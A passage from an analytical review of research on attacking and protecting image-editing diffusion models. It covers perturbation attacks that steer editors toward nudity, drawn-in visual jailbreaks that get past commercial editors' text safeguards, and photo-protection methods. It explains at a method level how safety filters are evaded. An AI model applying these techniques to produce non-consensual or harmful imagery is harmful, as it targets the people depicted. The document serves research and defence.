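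A success rate also does not measure whether the person in the result is recognisable, which greatly affects the harm. InstructPix2Pix often made drastic changes across the whole picture, and both editors drew faces poorly when they could change them. Zeng and colleagues conclude that realistic results require protecting the face from the edit. Of the two editors, only the inpainter allows this, so at equal success rates it is probably the more dangerous tool for abusing a real person's photograph.

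### Whole-picture edits and detectors that disagree

Wang and colleagues tested PReMA on inpainting and on style transfer, in which the editor may change the whole picture. They expected style transfer to be harder to attack because the perturbation has to control a larger area. They used 50 photographs and 20 harmless prompts, ran two detectors on the outputs, Q16 and Stable Diffusion's own safety checker, and reported the average of the two rates. The results below are all percentages for Stable Diffusion 1.5.

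| Task and target | Safety checker | Q16 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inpainting, sexual | 80 | 48 | 64 |
| Style transfer, sexual | 89 | 48 | 68.5 |
| Inpainting, disturbing | 48 | 78 | 63 |
| Style transfer, disturbing | 20 | 98 | 59 |

Wang and colleagues report the last average as 60, although 20 and 98 average 59. Their other runs of the inpainting test for sexual content averaged 61 and 62.

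These averages don't support the expectation that whole-picture edits are harder to attack. Style transfer scored slightly higher for sexual content and slightly lower for disturbing content, but with so few photographs neither gap means much. The detectors also disagree about disturbing content. Inpainting was far easier to attack according to the safety checker, while style transfer was far easier according to Q16. An average of 59 made from 20 and 98 therefore doesn't represent either detector's result.

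The disagreement arises partly because developers built the safety checker around a short list of mainly sexual concepts, so it misses a good deal of gore. Both detectors also classify the whole picture, so unsafe content that fills the frame should be easier to detect than the same content in a small rectangle. Style transfer may therefore have a higher rate because its unsafe content is easier to detect, even if the attack worked no better.

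Results varied more by inpainter than by task. PReMA averaged 64 per cent for sexual content on the Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.0 inpainters, but 44 and 37 per cent on versions 2.1 and 2.2 of Kandinsky, another family of image models. Kandinsky isn't necessarily safer, because Wang and colleagues stopped the attack early on all four models, and they found in a follow-up that it took much longer to reach its full effect on the Kandinsky models.

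### What would unaltered photographs have produced?

To measure what a perturbation contributes, one has to subtract the rate at which the same editor turns unaltered photographs into unsafe pictures when given the same harmless prompts. Neither Zeng and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues report that rate. The omission matters especially for Zeng and colleagues, who took their photographs from the "sexy" category of a collection meant for training classifiers of explicit images. They removed the photographs that a classifier marked as unsafe, but most of the remaining ones still showed people's bodies.

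Their measure of nudity makes the problem worse because the labels it counts as a success include a bare male chest, which is common in ordinary beach photographs. If the mask covers a man's shirt and the rest of the picture shows a beach, an inpainter could easily produce a bare chest without any perturbation.

The weaker attacks give a rough idea of how large the clean rate might be. On InstructPix2Pix, direct optimisation and the encoder-only attack work quite differently, but both reached about 19 per cent for nudity. That would make sense if neither did much and about 19 per cent of the unaltered photographs would have counted as successes anyway. On the inpainter, the weakest attack reached 41.5 per cent. If these were the clean rates, AdvI2I's perturbation would add about 62 points on InstructPix2Pix and 41 on the inpainter, and the mask-free editor would be the easier one to steer.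 This is only an illustration, because a weak attack's rate may be higher or even lower than the clean rate, but it shows how a missing control could reverse the comparison.

PReMA's tests across models come closer to a control. Wang and colleagues altered photographs for Kandinsky 2.2 and gave them to the Stable Diffusion 1.5 inpainter, and the detectors found sexual content in 11 per cent of the results on average. Photographs altered for Stable Diffusion 1.5 itself gave 61 per cent in the same test. A perturbation made for Kandinsky seems to have little effect on Stable Diffusion, so the rate for unaltered photographs was probably not far from 11 per cent. Most of PReMA's success on this inpainter would then be due to the perturbation.

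*AnyBreak* (Lu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) presents an attack that needs no access to the editor. It alters the photograph so that general-purpose image encoders give it a similar representation to an unsafe target picture. This should steer the editor if it responds to the same resemblance. In an early version, the attack succeeded in 46 per cent of cases with a perturbation budget of only 2/255, and in 60 per cent at 16/255. So faint a change as 2/255, computed without the editor, seems unlikely to have steered nearly half of the edits. Many of them would probably have counted as unsafe without the attack.

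In another experiment, however, Lu and colleagues generated pictures from clean photographs with clean prompts and measured their distance from a set of unsafe concepts, on a scale from 0 to 1. The average distance was about 0.8, compared with less than 0.3 when the photograph or the prompt was unsafe. If half of the clean edits had been unsafe, that average should have been lower. But a distance can't be subtracted from a success rate, so this result doesn't supply the missing figure.

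### How visible the alterations are

AdvI2I changes photographs much more than the protective perturbations discussed so far. Zeng and colleagues report a peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) of 18.79 decibels between altered and original photographs. This measure falls as the typical error grows:

$$\mathrm{PSNR} = 20 \log_{10}\left(\frac{255}{\mathrm{RMSE}}\right)$$

A PSNR of 18.79 decibels corresponds to a root-mean-square error (RMSE) of about 29 out of 255 per colour value. A perturbation that stays within 16/255 always has a PSNR of at least 24 decibels, so AdvI2I's alterations are well over that limit, and a person comparing the two photographs would probably notice them. Structural similarity, which Zeng and colleagues also measured, was fairly high at 0.88 out of 1. This suggests that much of the change is broad shifts in brightness or colour, which leave outlines intact.

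Heavy distortion alone does not explain the attack's success. The encoder-only attack distorted photographs by the same amount, 18.80 decibels, and succeeded half as often on the inpainter. Halving AdvI2I's budget only lowered its success rate on InstructPix2Pix from 81.5 to 76.5 per cent.

Visibility also matters less here than for protection, since a malicious user knows that the picture is altered and doesn't mind. Experiments still need a limit on the alteration to be meaningful, because without one an attacker could paint the unsafe content straight into the photograph and let the editor pass it through. Wang and colleagues describe PReMA's perturbations as imperceptible, but their algorithm sets no limit on them and they report no measure of distortion, which leaves a gap in the evidence for the attack.

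### Transfer to other editors

To test transfer, Zeng and colleagues trained AdvI2I against the Stable Diffusion 1.5 inpainter and then tried the altered photographs on five others.

| Target model | Attack success rate for nudity (per cent) |
|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 (source) | 82.5 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.0 | 80.5 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 84.0 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 34.0 |
| FLUX.1-dev inpainter | 74.0 |
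| SDXL-Turbo | 62.5 |

Zeng and colleagues suspect that Stable Diffusion 3 resisted the attack because its developers had removed explicit images from its training data, and an editor that never learned to draw nudity can't easily be steered into drawing it. The result for FLUX partly supports this explanation. Like Stable Diffusion 3, FLUX has its own autoencoder, yet the attack still reached 74 per cent, so a new autoencoder is not enough to stop it. But Stability AI had also filtered explicit images out of the training data for Stable Diffusion 2.0, and AdvI2I remained almost as effective on that model. Either that filtering was less thorough or something else protects Stable Diffusion 3.

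AdvI2I's transfer to Stable Diffusion 2.1 is a little suspicious, because the attack trained on version 1.5 succeeded more often there (84.0 per cent) than one trained directly on 2.1 (78.5 per cent). The gap could be chance, but perturbations usually lose strength when they move to another model. AdvI2I's broad changes may push any image model towards bare skin, or these photographs and masks may often lead to nudity without a perturbation. Editing the unperturbed photographs with each target model would distinguish between these explanations.

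PReMA transfers less well. For sexual content, photographs altered for Stable Diffusion 1.5 succeeded in 45 per cent of cases on Stable Diffusion 2.0 and 47 per cent on Kandinsky 2.1. On Kandinsky 2.2 they succeeded in 61 per cent of cases, compared with 40 per cent for photographs altered for that model. Photographs altered for Kandinsky succeeded on Stable Diffusion in between 11 and 16 per cent of cases. Wang and colleagues think this asymmetry arises because Kandinsky incorporates parts of Stable Diffusion, and they name poor transfer between architectures as PReMA's main limitation.

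### A later retest

AdvI2I did worse when Lu and colleagues compared it with their own attack on the Stable Diffusion 1.5 inpainter, succeeding 62.8 per cent of the time against the original 82.5. They measured 42.2 per cent for MMA-Diffusion, close to the 42.0 that Zeng and colleagues found. When they removed the sensitive words from MMA-Diffusion's prompts, its success fell to 22.2 per cent, which confirms that the attack depends heavily on the text.

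The retest is only partly independent. Lu and colleagues drew their photographs from the same "sexy" category, so any problem with the clean rate carries over. They were also promoting a rival attack, and researchers tend to tune their own method more carefully than the methods they compare it with. The two teams may also have allowed AdvI2I to change the photograph by different amounts. A 20-point drop is therefore not surprising, and the attack clearly still worked to some degree. Lu and colleagues didn't rerun it on InstructPix2Pix, so the comparison between masked and mask-free editing still depends on Zeng and colleagues' numbers.

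Lu and colleagues' attack works better on the inpainters than on InstructPix2Pix. It succeeded in 84.5 per cent of cases on Stable Diffusion 1.5 Inpainting, 85.4 per cent on the version 2 inpainter and 61.8 per cent on InstructPix2Pix. The editors rank in the same order under direct optimisation and the encoder-only attack. Again, this could be because the mask removes the clothes or because the inpainter's clean rate is higher. Lu and colleagues claim that their method works on any text-to-image model, but all three editors they tested belong to the Stable Diffusion family. There are no published results for any of these attacks on FLUX.1 Kontext, Qwen-Image or the closed editors that most people use in late 2026.

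### Is an altered image any use when a prompt would do?

Zeng and colleagues found that, on the Stable Diffusion 1.5 inpainter, an explicit prompt with an unaltered photograph succeeded in 96.5 per cent of cases, compared with 82.5 per cent for AdvI2I. The explicit prompt also avoids the computation needed to alter the photograph, so anyone who runs this inpainter themselves has no reason to alter it.

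Some image-editing apps apply a fixed prompt, such as one that turns a portrait into a cartoon, and the user supplies only the picture. Wang and colleagues designed PReMA for this case. An attacker would not need to know the exact prompt, because photographs altered for one prompt worked nearly as well with four others. The average success rate for producing sexual content with the inpainting model was 57 to 62 per cent with the new prompts, compared with 62 per cent with the original one.

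Other services screen the text, which stops most disguised prompts but not attacks that use a harmless prompt. None of the five kinds of disguised prompt that Zeng and colleagues tried succeeded more than 20 per cent of the time against a language-model filter. *Text-Aware, Vision-Blind* (2026), a benchmark study of four image-editing systems, paired safe and unsafe photographs with different kinds of edit request in 11 categories of risk. It found a systematic mismatch between the systems' handling of text and of images, which suggests that services screen one input more closely than the other. The study recorded only whether a system allowed or refused each request, so it doesn't show how often the resulting pictures were harmful. A perturbed photograph should be even harder to catch than an unsafe one, because it looks like an ordinary picture.

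The reply holds for a fairly narrow set of services. The service has to run a model that can produce the unsafe content, and the attacker needs a similar model on which to compute the perturbation. An app built on an older Stable Diffusion inpainter meets both conditions, and perturbations transfer well between those versions, but a closed editor of unknown design may not meet either condition. The service also has to let the result through. When the content is sexual, the basic versions of AdvI2I and PReMA mostly fail against a check on the finished picture, although both teams built variants to get past such a check.

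## Unsafe instructions drawn inside the image

Many recent editors interpret arrows, circles and written words in the uploaded picture as instructions. An attacker can therefore leave the prompt box empty and put the unsafe request on the picture, which is easier than crafting a perturbation. In *When the Prompt Becomes Visual*, Hou, Sun and colleagues (2026) tried this on four commercial editors, and each refused fewer than a third of the requests.

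### Marks and words as instructions

People ordinarily use such marks for harmless edits. *ScribbleEdit* (2026), a benchmark for edits requested by scribbles alone, points out that a scribble shows a location more conveniently and accurately than a sentence does. ChatGPT Images 2.5, released in September 2026, lets people show where they want a change instead of relying only on words, according to Axios' *Hands on with ChatGPT's new image editor* (2026). In November OpenAI extended image markup to its API, which other companies' software uses, according to Mediasat's *OpenAI’s new Images 2.6 model can create animated GIFs* (2026). In *VibeEdit*, Zhao, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained an editor that needs no separate text prompt, only marks and optional short notes on the picture.

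Qwen-Image forms its text condition partly from the photograph, so a word written on the photograph can take the same path as a typed one. InstructPix2Pix has no such path, so it probably treats writing on the photograph as part of the image to preserve.

*Exploring Typographic Visual Prompts Injection Threats in Cross-Modality Generation Models* (2025) had already shown that words in an input picture could change the output of image-to-image models, including GPT-4 and the commercial service Dreamina. Hou and colleagues call their attack the first "visual-to-visual" jailbreak (a jailbreak is an input that gets a model past its safety restrictions). Given the earlier work, that claim holds at most for attacks that put the whole request in the picture.

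### A drawn outline and a true mask

An outline around a face marks where to edit, as a mask does, but the editor can still change pixels outside it. With a true mask, the software can keep those pixels fixed. *From Plans to Pixels* (2026) describes a system that plans edits in several steps. The system uses a mask-guided version of FLUX.1 Kontext for local changes because whole-image editors have difficulty making them precisely.

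*CannyEdit* (2025) tested the difference by giving FLUX.1 Kontext and Qwen-Image's editing model a region in three ways, one of them an oval drawn on the picture. Neither editor kept its edit precisely within the region. The test was used to promote a rival method, and editors trained on marks should do better, but unrequested changes are still common in mask-free editing. In examples from *Rethinking Where to Edit* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026), an editor beautified a person and moved an elephant without being asked to. Google's model card for *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image* lists occasional confusion between left and right.

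The distinction is less sharp in some newer mask-guided editors. They encode the mask as another input image and process it much like the photograph, according to *MaskFlow* (2026). The mask is then also only information for the model, unless the software blanks the editable region or restores the original pixels outside it.

Drawing an outline on a protected photograph is close to mask-free editing, because the marks cover only a few pixels and the editor still receives the rest of the perturbation.

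### Legible instructions and computed perturbations

Anyone can draw an instruction into an image with ordinary drawing software. Unlike a computed perturbation, it requires no gradients, weights or knowledge of the editor's design, and people who look at the picture can read it.

The attack depends on the editor reading the instruction, so it should work on any editor that can interpret the instruction, and a perturbation budget doesn't apply. Shrinking or compressing the photograph, which weakens many perturbations, should make little difference as long as the writing stays readable. A human moderator would notice the writing immediately, but OpenAI's users create 4 billion images a week, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026). That is too many for people to review, so a service of that size needs automated checks to find the instruction.

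### The IESBench benchmark

Hou and colleagues built IESBench to measure how often editors follow harmful instructions drawn inside an image. It contains 1,054 pictures in 15 risk categories, including violence, sexual images made without consent, false medical images, altered contracts and price tags, removed copyright notices and tampered evidence. These categories cover far more than the nudity and violence in most tests of steering attacks.

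Image models generated 846 of the underlying pictures, 193 came from public collections of real images, and 15 came from an earlier benchmark. The team removed unrealistic and duplicate pictures and checked that the rest were harmless. They then added the harmful instruction to each picture and wrote a text version of it for comparison. Four fifths of the pictures are synthetic, and some were made by models from the same families as the editors being tested. The results are therefore weaker evidence about photographs of real people, for which a service may apply stricter rules.

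One of the benchmark's four measures is attack success rate, the share of requests that the editor does not refuse. An attack therefore counts as successful even if the editor misreads the marks and returns the picture unchanged. The harmfulness score runs from 1, for a refusal, to 5, for a harmful picture good enough to use. Editing validity measures whether the editor made the intended change without spoiling the picture. Google's Gemini 3 Pro judges both harmfulness and editing validity by comparing the original picture with the result.

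The fourth measure, the high-risk ratio, combines them. For a set of requests $D$, it is the share whose result is valid and scores at least 4:

$$\mathrm{HRR} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{d \in D}\mathbf{1}[\mathrm{HS}(d) \ge 4]\cdot \mathrm{EV}(d)$$

Here $\mathrm{HS}$ is the harmfulness score, and $\mathrm{EV}$ is 1 for a valid edit and 0 otherwise. This ratio is closer than the attack success rate to Zeng and colleagues' measure of success, which counted unsafe pictures rather than requests the model did not refuse.

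### Results on commercial and open editors

All figures except the harmfulness score are percentages of the 1,054 requests.

| Editor | Attack success rate | Valid edits | High-risk ratio | Mean harmfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Image 1.5 | 70.3 | 63.0 | 52.0 | 3.2 |
| Nano Banana Pro | 80.9 | 79.1 | 70.6 | 3.8 |
| Seedream 4.5 | 94.1 | 86.3 | 83.8 | 4.4 |
| Qwen-Image-Edit | 97.5 | 87.7 | 73.8 | 4.1 |

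The paper's abstract gives 70.1 per cent for GPT Image 1.5, a difference too small to matter.

Nano Banana Pro refused about a fifth of the requests and Qwen-Image-Edit almost none, yet their high-risk ratios are only three percentage points apart. Nano Banana Pro is better at following the marks. Of the requests it accepted, 98 per cent produced valid edits, compared with 90 per cent for Qwen-Image-Edit. Some failures were strange rather than harmful, such as when one editor added stick figures riding a horse.

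Acceptance rates varied widely between categories. GPT Image 1.5 accepted 95.7 per cent of the requests to tamper with copyright marks, while Nano Banana Pro accepted 41.3 per cent. In the child-abuse category, the same two editors accepted 39.8 and 30.8 per cent, while Seedream and Qwen-Image-Edit refused no requests. No commercial editor refused any request to turn an ordinary picture into a disgusting or frightening one, but a service might allow such pictures, in which case there was no safeguard to get past. Some categories are also very small. Every percentage for visual instructions on dangerous acts is a multiple of ten, which suggests that the category contains about ten pictures.

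The three open models, BAGEL, FLUX.2 dev and a local copy of Qwen-Image-Edit, all have an attack success rate of 100 per cent. This reveals little about the attack, because Hou and colleagues ran these models without a filter to refuse requests, so harmful typed requests would also have succeeded 100 per cent of the time. The high-risk ratios, 70.6, 84.6 and 90.3 per cent respectively, are more informative because they depend on whether the model could carry out the request. They are still hard to compare with the commercial results, since the team gave the local models a prompt enhancer to help them with visual instructions.

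Hou and colleagues conclude that stronger models produce more harmful results under this attack. They cite LongCat-Image, a weaker open editor. About 70 per cent of its results scored only 2 for harmfulness because it often failed to follow the marks. In another of the paper's tests, however, LongCat-Image averaged 4.3 without any defence. If 70 per cent of the results score 2, the average cannot exceed 2.9, so the two tests must have differed in some way that the paper does not explain. The conclusion is plausible, but this example supports it poorly.

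### Agreement between the judge and people

All the measures except the attack success rate, three in total, depend on the judge. Hou and colleagues had people assess 5 per cent of the edited pictures. Gemini 3 Pro's assessments had a correlation of 0.79 with the human ones, and Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.67. Both figures were higher than for the four other judge models, and a kappa of 0.67 is decent agreement for something as subjective as harm.

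The high-risk ratio was almost the same by the judge's count (75.0 per cent) and the human count (75.1 per cent), because individual errors largely cancelled out. But the judge gave a higher mean harmfulness score, 4.2 against 3.7, and accepted fewer edits as valid, 78.8 per cent against 86.4. The judge's instructions may contribute to the high scores, because they suggest raising the score when the harm affects a group or the public. People also voted on which judge gave the best assessment. The paper's text puts Gemini 3 Pro first with 29.3 per cent of the votes, but its table gives that share to GPT 5.2 and 25.4 per cent to Gemini.

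### Why editors refuse typed requests more often

Hou and colleagues argue that developers have concentrated safety training and filters on text. A guard model can easily recognise a harmful sentence, but to recognise a harmful drawing it must work out which object the marks refer to and what the result would be. They add that pictures covered in marks may be unlike the examples in safety training.

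To test this, they gave the commercial editors a fifth of the benchmark twice, once with typed instructions and once with drawn ones. Ye, Fan and colleagues (2026) made the same comparison in October in *When the Editing Intent Is Split*, using newer editors and 766 cases, some from IESBench. The table gives percentages.

| Editor | Tested by | Not refused, typed | Not refused, drawn | High-risk, typed | High-risk, drawn |
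|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Image 1.5 | Hou and colleagues | 46.8 | 71.7 | 42.0 | 54.1 |
| Nano Banana Pro | Hou and colleagues | 48.8 | 84.4 | 44.9 | 71.2 |
| Qwen-Image-Edit | Hou and colleagues | 88.8 | 96.1 | 72.2 | 71.7 |
| Seedream 4.5 | Hou and colleagues | 93.2 | 93.7 | 86.3 | 84.9 |
| GPT Image 2 | Ye and colleagues | 18.0 | 59.5 | 16.0 | 55.1 |
| Nano Banana Pro | Ye and colleagues | 40.4 | 65.9 | 37.1 | 61.4 |
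| Qwen-Image-3.0-Pro | Ye and colleagues | 48.2 | 74.6 | 43.2 | 61.4 |
| Seedream-5.0-Pro | Ye and colleagues | 55.5 | 80.6 | 50.2 | 73.6 |

In the earlier test, drawing the request instead of typing it helped attackers a great deal against the two editors that often refused typed requests, but hardly helped against the two that rarely refused them. This fits the explanation that drawing works by avoiding text safeguards, since an attacker gains little by avoiding a weak one.

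The three newer editors give stronger support, because they refuse typed requests far more often than their predecessors did, but their rates for drawn requests fell much less. Part of any change comes from the tests using different cases, and Nano Banana Pro, which appears in both, gives an idea of how much. Its rate fell by 8 points for typed requests and 18 for drawn ones. The newer editors' rates fell by 29 to 41 points for typed requests, far more than Nano Banana Pro's, but by only 12 to 22 for drawn ones. Their developers therefore seem to have improved the handling of text much more than that of drawings, although Google may also have changed Nano Banana Pro's safeguards between the tests.

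Ye and colleagues also compared written and wordless instructions inside the picture, using 100 cases on GPT Image 2. The wordless instructions avoided refusal in 61 per cent of cases, compared with 42 per cent for written ones, but led to high-risk edits in 8 per cent, compared with 27 per cent. An instruction that is harder for a safeguard to interpret can also be harder for the editor to interpret. When they split the request between the typed prompt and the picture, however, the high-risk ratio on the full set was 62 to 74 per cent across the four editors, at least as high on each as for fully drawn requests.

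None of these tests shows whether the attacks work because safety training on images is weak or because marked pictures are unfamiliar to the model. With closed services, it is also impossible to tell whether the model or a filter around it refused the request. Hou and colleagues' defence has the editor's vision-language model judge the request in words before editing, and it relies on the same idea that safety training is stronger in text.

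### Developers' own figures

OpenAI reports much lower rates of unsafe output in its *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*. On prompts designed to break its rules, users would have received an unsafe picture in 1.09 per cent of cases with the larger model, 1.41 per cent with the faster one and 1.64 per cent with Images 2.0. The differences are not statistically significant. The safeguards include a check that analyses the input image and the prompt together, which is the kind needed for drawn instructions, but OpenAI gives no separate result for such instructions.

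OpenAI's safeguards check images as well as text. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) reports that, in the standard mode, the image check caught 87.3 per cent of the pictures that broke the rules and the prompt check caught 77.2 per cent. The image check can catch a harmful result however the user asked for it, so Hou and colleagues' explanation must be incomplete for this service.

Drawn instructions alone cannot explain the whole gap between OpenAI's figures and those of Ye and colleagues. When Ye and colleagues typed their requests, GPT Image 2 (presumably the model behind Images 2.0) still produced high-risk pictures in 16.0 per cent of cases, about ten times OpenAI's figure. The two teams used different requests and definitions of harm, and their requests may have passed through different safeguards. Ye and colleagues did not test Images 2.5 or 2.6, the versions in which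 OpenAI expanded the marking tools.

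## Protecting photographs from editors that need no mask

A mask-free editor receives the whole protective perturbation, apart from what resizing removes. That helps the owner of a photograph, but the owner doesn't know what the instruction will be, and without a mask it can ask for anything from a new sky to the same person in a different place. The best protections now make most edits fail on open editors. In the one published test on three commercial services, the protections aimed at the editing model itself did very little.

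### What each protection tries to change

PhotoGuard, the method from *Raising the Cost of Malicious AI-Powered Image Editing*, comes in two versions. The encoder attack moves the photograph's latent towards a target:

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \eta}\ \|\mathcal{E}(x+\delta) - z_{\text{target}}\|_2^2$$

As before, $x$ is the photograph, $\delta$ the perturbation, $\eta$ the budget and $\mathcal{E}$ the encoder. The target $z_{\text{target}}$ is the latent of an uninformative image, such as the plain grey one described in *JPEG Compressed Images Can Bypass Protections Against AI Editing* (2023). If the attack works, the denoiser receives a latent close to $z_{\text{target}}$ and has little of the photograph left to edit.

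The diffusion attack moves the finished edit instead:

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \eta}\ \|f(x+\delta) - x_{\text{target}}\|_2^2$$

Here $f$ is the complete editor, from encoder to decoder, with a chosen prompt, and $x_{\text{target}}$ is the picture the owner wants it to produce, such as a black image.

AdvDM, from 2023, raises the denoiser's training loss on the photograph:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \eta}\ \mathbb{E}_{t,\epsilon}\left[\,\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, \tau_\theta(y))\|_2^2\,\right]$$

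The noisy latent $z_t$ now comes from $\mathcal{E}(x+\delta)$. As in the training loss, $\epsilon$ is the added noise, $\epsilon_\theta$ the denoiser, $t$ the timestep and $\tau_\theta(y)$ the encoded prompt. Training changes the model's weights to lower this loss, but AdvDM changes the photograph to raise it, so that the denoiser makes large errors on the photograph. AdvDM samples a random timestep and random noise in each round.

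Mist combines a semantic term, which is AdvDM's loss, with a textural term that pulls the image's latent towards that of a target picture, as PhotoGuard's encoder attack does. A weight sets the balance between the two terms.

Score-distillation methods save computation. By the chain rule, the gradient of AdvDM's loss is a product of three factors: the prediction error, the denoiser's sensitivity to its input, and the latent's sensitivity to the pixels. Score distillation leaves out the middle factor:

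$$\nabla_\delta \approx \mathbb{E}_{t,\epsilon}\left[\left(\frac{\partial z_t}{\partial \delta}\right)^{\!\top}\left(\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,\tau_\theta(y)) - \epsilon\right)\right]$$

The denoiser must still make a prediction, but the gradient passes back only through the encoder. Gu and colleagues describe this as an attack on the encoder, the weak point of a latent diffusion model.

EditShield (2024) is a protection against editors that follow instructions, such as InstructPix2Pix. It pushes the latent away from the original without choosing a destination:

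$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \eta}\ \|\mathcal{E}(x+\delta) - \mathcal{E}(x)\|_2^2$$

EditShield's untargeted objective also penalises large perturbations. The method applies random blurring, small rotations or cropping while computing the perturbation, so that the protection withstands such changes. *MIRAGE* attributes nearly the same objective to PhotoGuard, so its "PhotoGuard" encoder baseline is closer to EditShield than to the grey-card attack.

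### Memory and time

PhotoGuard's diffusion attack needs a lot of memory as well as time, because passing a gradient back through a network normally requires storing the intermediate results of every layer.

The table combines two sets of measurements. Gu and colleagues timed 20 rounds of each method on Stable Diffusion 3 with a recent consumer graphics card. *Universal Image Immunization against Diffusion-based Image Editing via Semantic Injection* reports the time and memory used by 100 rounds on the much smaller Stable Diffusion 1.5, so times are comparable only within a column.

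| Protection | Gradient passes through | Seconds, SD 3 | Seconds, SD 1.5 | Memory, SD 1.5 (GB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PhotoGuard, encoder | Encoder | 8.4 | 8.0 | 6.5 |
| Score distillation | Encoder | 10.7 | – | – |
| AdvDM | Encoder, one denoiser call | 14.9 | – | – |
| Mist | Encoder, one denoiser call | 25.6 | – | – |
| PhotoGuard, diffusion | Encoder, many denoiser calls, decoder | 311.0 | 212.5 | 30.8 |

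Few photograph owners have a graphics card with 31 gigabytes of memory. On an ordinary processor, the encoder attack took about five minutes per photograph and the diffusion attack took 45 minutes.

### A failed edit and a merely different one

Most papers on protection measure only how much a perturbation changes the editor's output, even if the user still gets the requested edit. For example, if someone asks an editor to put a dog in the snow, a perturbation might move the trees and change the dog's pose but still leave the dog in the snow.

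| Measure | What it compares | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|
| PSNR, SSIM, FSIM, VIFp, LPIPS | Edits of the protected and the unprotected photograph | That the two edits differ |
| CLIP similarity | The original photograph and the edit | How much of the subject survived |
| Face matching | The original face and the edited one | Whether the person is still recognisable |
| BRISQUE, FID | The edit alone, or edits and real pictures as groups | How natural the edits look |
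| Success judged by people or a model | The original, the instruction and the edit | Whether the edit failed |

Random noise also changes how a photograph is edited, so a difference from the clean edit is weak evidence that a protection works. When Gu and colleagues added noise with the same perturbation budget as the protections, Stable Diffusion 3's edits differed from the clean ones by an LPIPS distance of 0.280. PhotoGuard's encoder attack reached 0.325 and EditShield 0.318, only slightly more than noise. On InstructPix2Pix, the encoder attack had a clear effect, reaching 0.559 against 0.195 for noise.

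Two protections can also change the output by about the same amount and still differ in how often they ruin it. On Stable Diffusion 3, AdvDM and Mist had LPIPS distances of 0.539 and 0.525, but 84 per cent of edits counted as failed with AdvDM, compared with 56 per cent with Mist.

Quality scores are also ambiguous because protections have different aims. PhotoGuard is meant to make edits look unrealistic, so a bad BRISQUE score suggests that it worked. Shen and colleagues count the same score as a defect because their protection, DeContext, is meant to produce a natural picture of somebody else. Face matching is a more direct test for portraits, since a forgery has failed if nobody can recognise the person, however good it looks, but it doesn't help with a photograph of a house.

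Judging whether an edit failed requires seeing the original, the instruction and the result. Judging whether protection caused the failure also requires knowing how often edits fail without it. In *VETO* (Grebe, Shakibania and colleagues, 2026), people judged edits of unprotected photographs. On AnyEdit, a collection of ordinary editing tasks, the large open editor FLUX.2 succeeded in 67 per cent of cases and the smaller FIBO-Edit in 65 per cent. If every failed edit counted as protection, about a third of these edits would have counted without any perturbation.

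Gu and colleagues report no such baseline. Their immunization success rate is the share of edits that two vision-language models both classify as ignoring the instruction or unusable. All ten protections they tested scored at least 77 per cent on InstructPix2Pix, an editor from 2022. Some of those edits would probably have failed without any protection.

### The unknown instruction

To use PhotoGuard's diffusion attack, a photograph's owner has to choose a prompt, and the perturbation then depends on how the editor handles that prompt. If someone else gives a different instruction, the denoiser's predictions change from the first step. The owner can't cover every instruction and has no obvious one to choose, whereas with a mask, owner and attacker might both pick the same sensitive region of a portrait.

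Gu and colleagues measured how much protection is lost when the instruction changes, using 500 pictures from Pico-Banana, an image-editing collection that includes landscapes, artworks, news pictures and portraits of public figures. They computed each perturbation with the picture's original instruction, at a budget of 8/255, and tested it with that instruction and five unrelated ones. On Stable Diffusion 3, the diffusion attack's LPIPS distance fell from 0.395 to 0.299 when the instruction changed. The encoder attack, which uses no instruction, fell only from 0.325 to 0.301. The diffusion attack therefore has no advantage when the instruction is unknown, and it takes 37 times as long as the encoder attack.

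Their own method, SPIN, tries to keep the diffusion attack's focus on the result without its cost. It starts an edit of the protected photograph, stops after the first step, and branches into four slightly different continuations by adding random noise. For each one it jumps straight to a prediction of the finished latent. With a flow-matching editor, whose network predicts the direction $\hat{v}$ from image to noise, the jump is

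$$\tilde{z}_0 = z_t - t\,\hat{v}(z_t, t)$$

SPIN then moves these predictions away from $z_{\text{ref}}$, the latent of a complete edit of the unprotected photograph:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \eta}\ \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left(1 - \frac{\langle \tilde{z}_0^{(k)}, z_{\text{ref}}\rangle}{\|\tilde{z}_0^{(k)}\|_2\,\|z_{\text{ref}}\|_2}\right)$$

$K$ is the number of continuations, and the bracket is the cosine distance, which is zero when two latents point in the same direction. The gradient passes through the encoder and only the first few calls to the denoiser. SPIN takes 16 seconds per photograph on Stable Diffusion 3. It uses branches because different instructions also lead the editor along different paths, so a perturbation that works on several paths should depend less on the instruction.

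The table gives immunization success rates in per cent, with seen instructions being those used to compute the perturbation.

| Protection | SD 3, seen | SD 3, unseen | InstructPix2Pix, seen | InstructPix2Pix, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PhotoGuard, encoder | 58 | 67 | 83 | 82 |
| PhotoGuard, diffusion | 66 | 64 | 83 | 81 |
| Score distillation | 64 | 69 | 86 | 84 |
| EditShield | 60 | 50 | 77 | 79 |
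| AdvDM | 84 | 68 | 85 | 82 |
| Mist | 56 | 66 | 86 | 83 |
| SPIN | 90 | 85 | 94 | 91 |

SPIN performs best in every test, and its lead is largest in the one that matters most, unseen instructions with the newer editor. Oddly, the encoder attack's success rate on Stable Diffusion 3 rose by nine points on unseen instructions, although its effect on the output fell slightly. The five new instructions were probably harder for the editor to follow, so more edits failed regardless of protection. SPIN's 85 per cent success rate will include some of those failures too.

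Most of the effect of SPIN (Single-step Projection in Stochastic Neighborhoods) seems to come from predicting the result in one step rather than from branching into several continuations. On Stable Diffusion 3, its LPIPS distance on unseen instructions was 0.570 with either one continuation or four. On InstructPix2Pix, using four continuations instead of one raised the distance from 0.515 to 0.554.

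### One perturbation for every photograph

With the universal method, the developers compute one pattern that owners can add to any photograph without further computation. The pattern is meant to make the editor treat every protected photograph as a picture of one fixed thing, such as a tiger.

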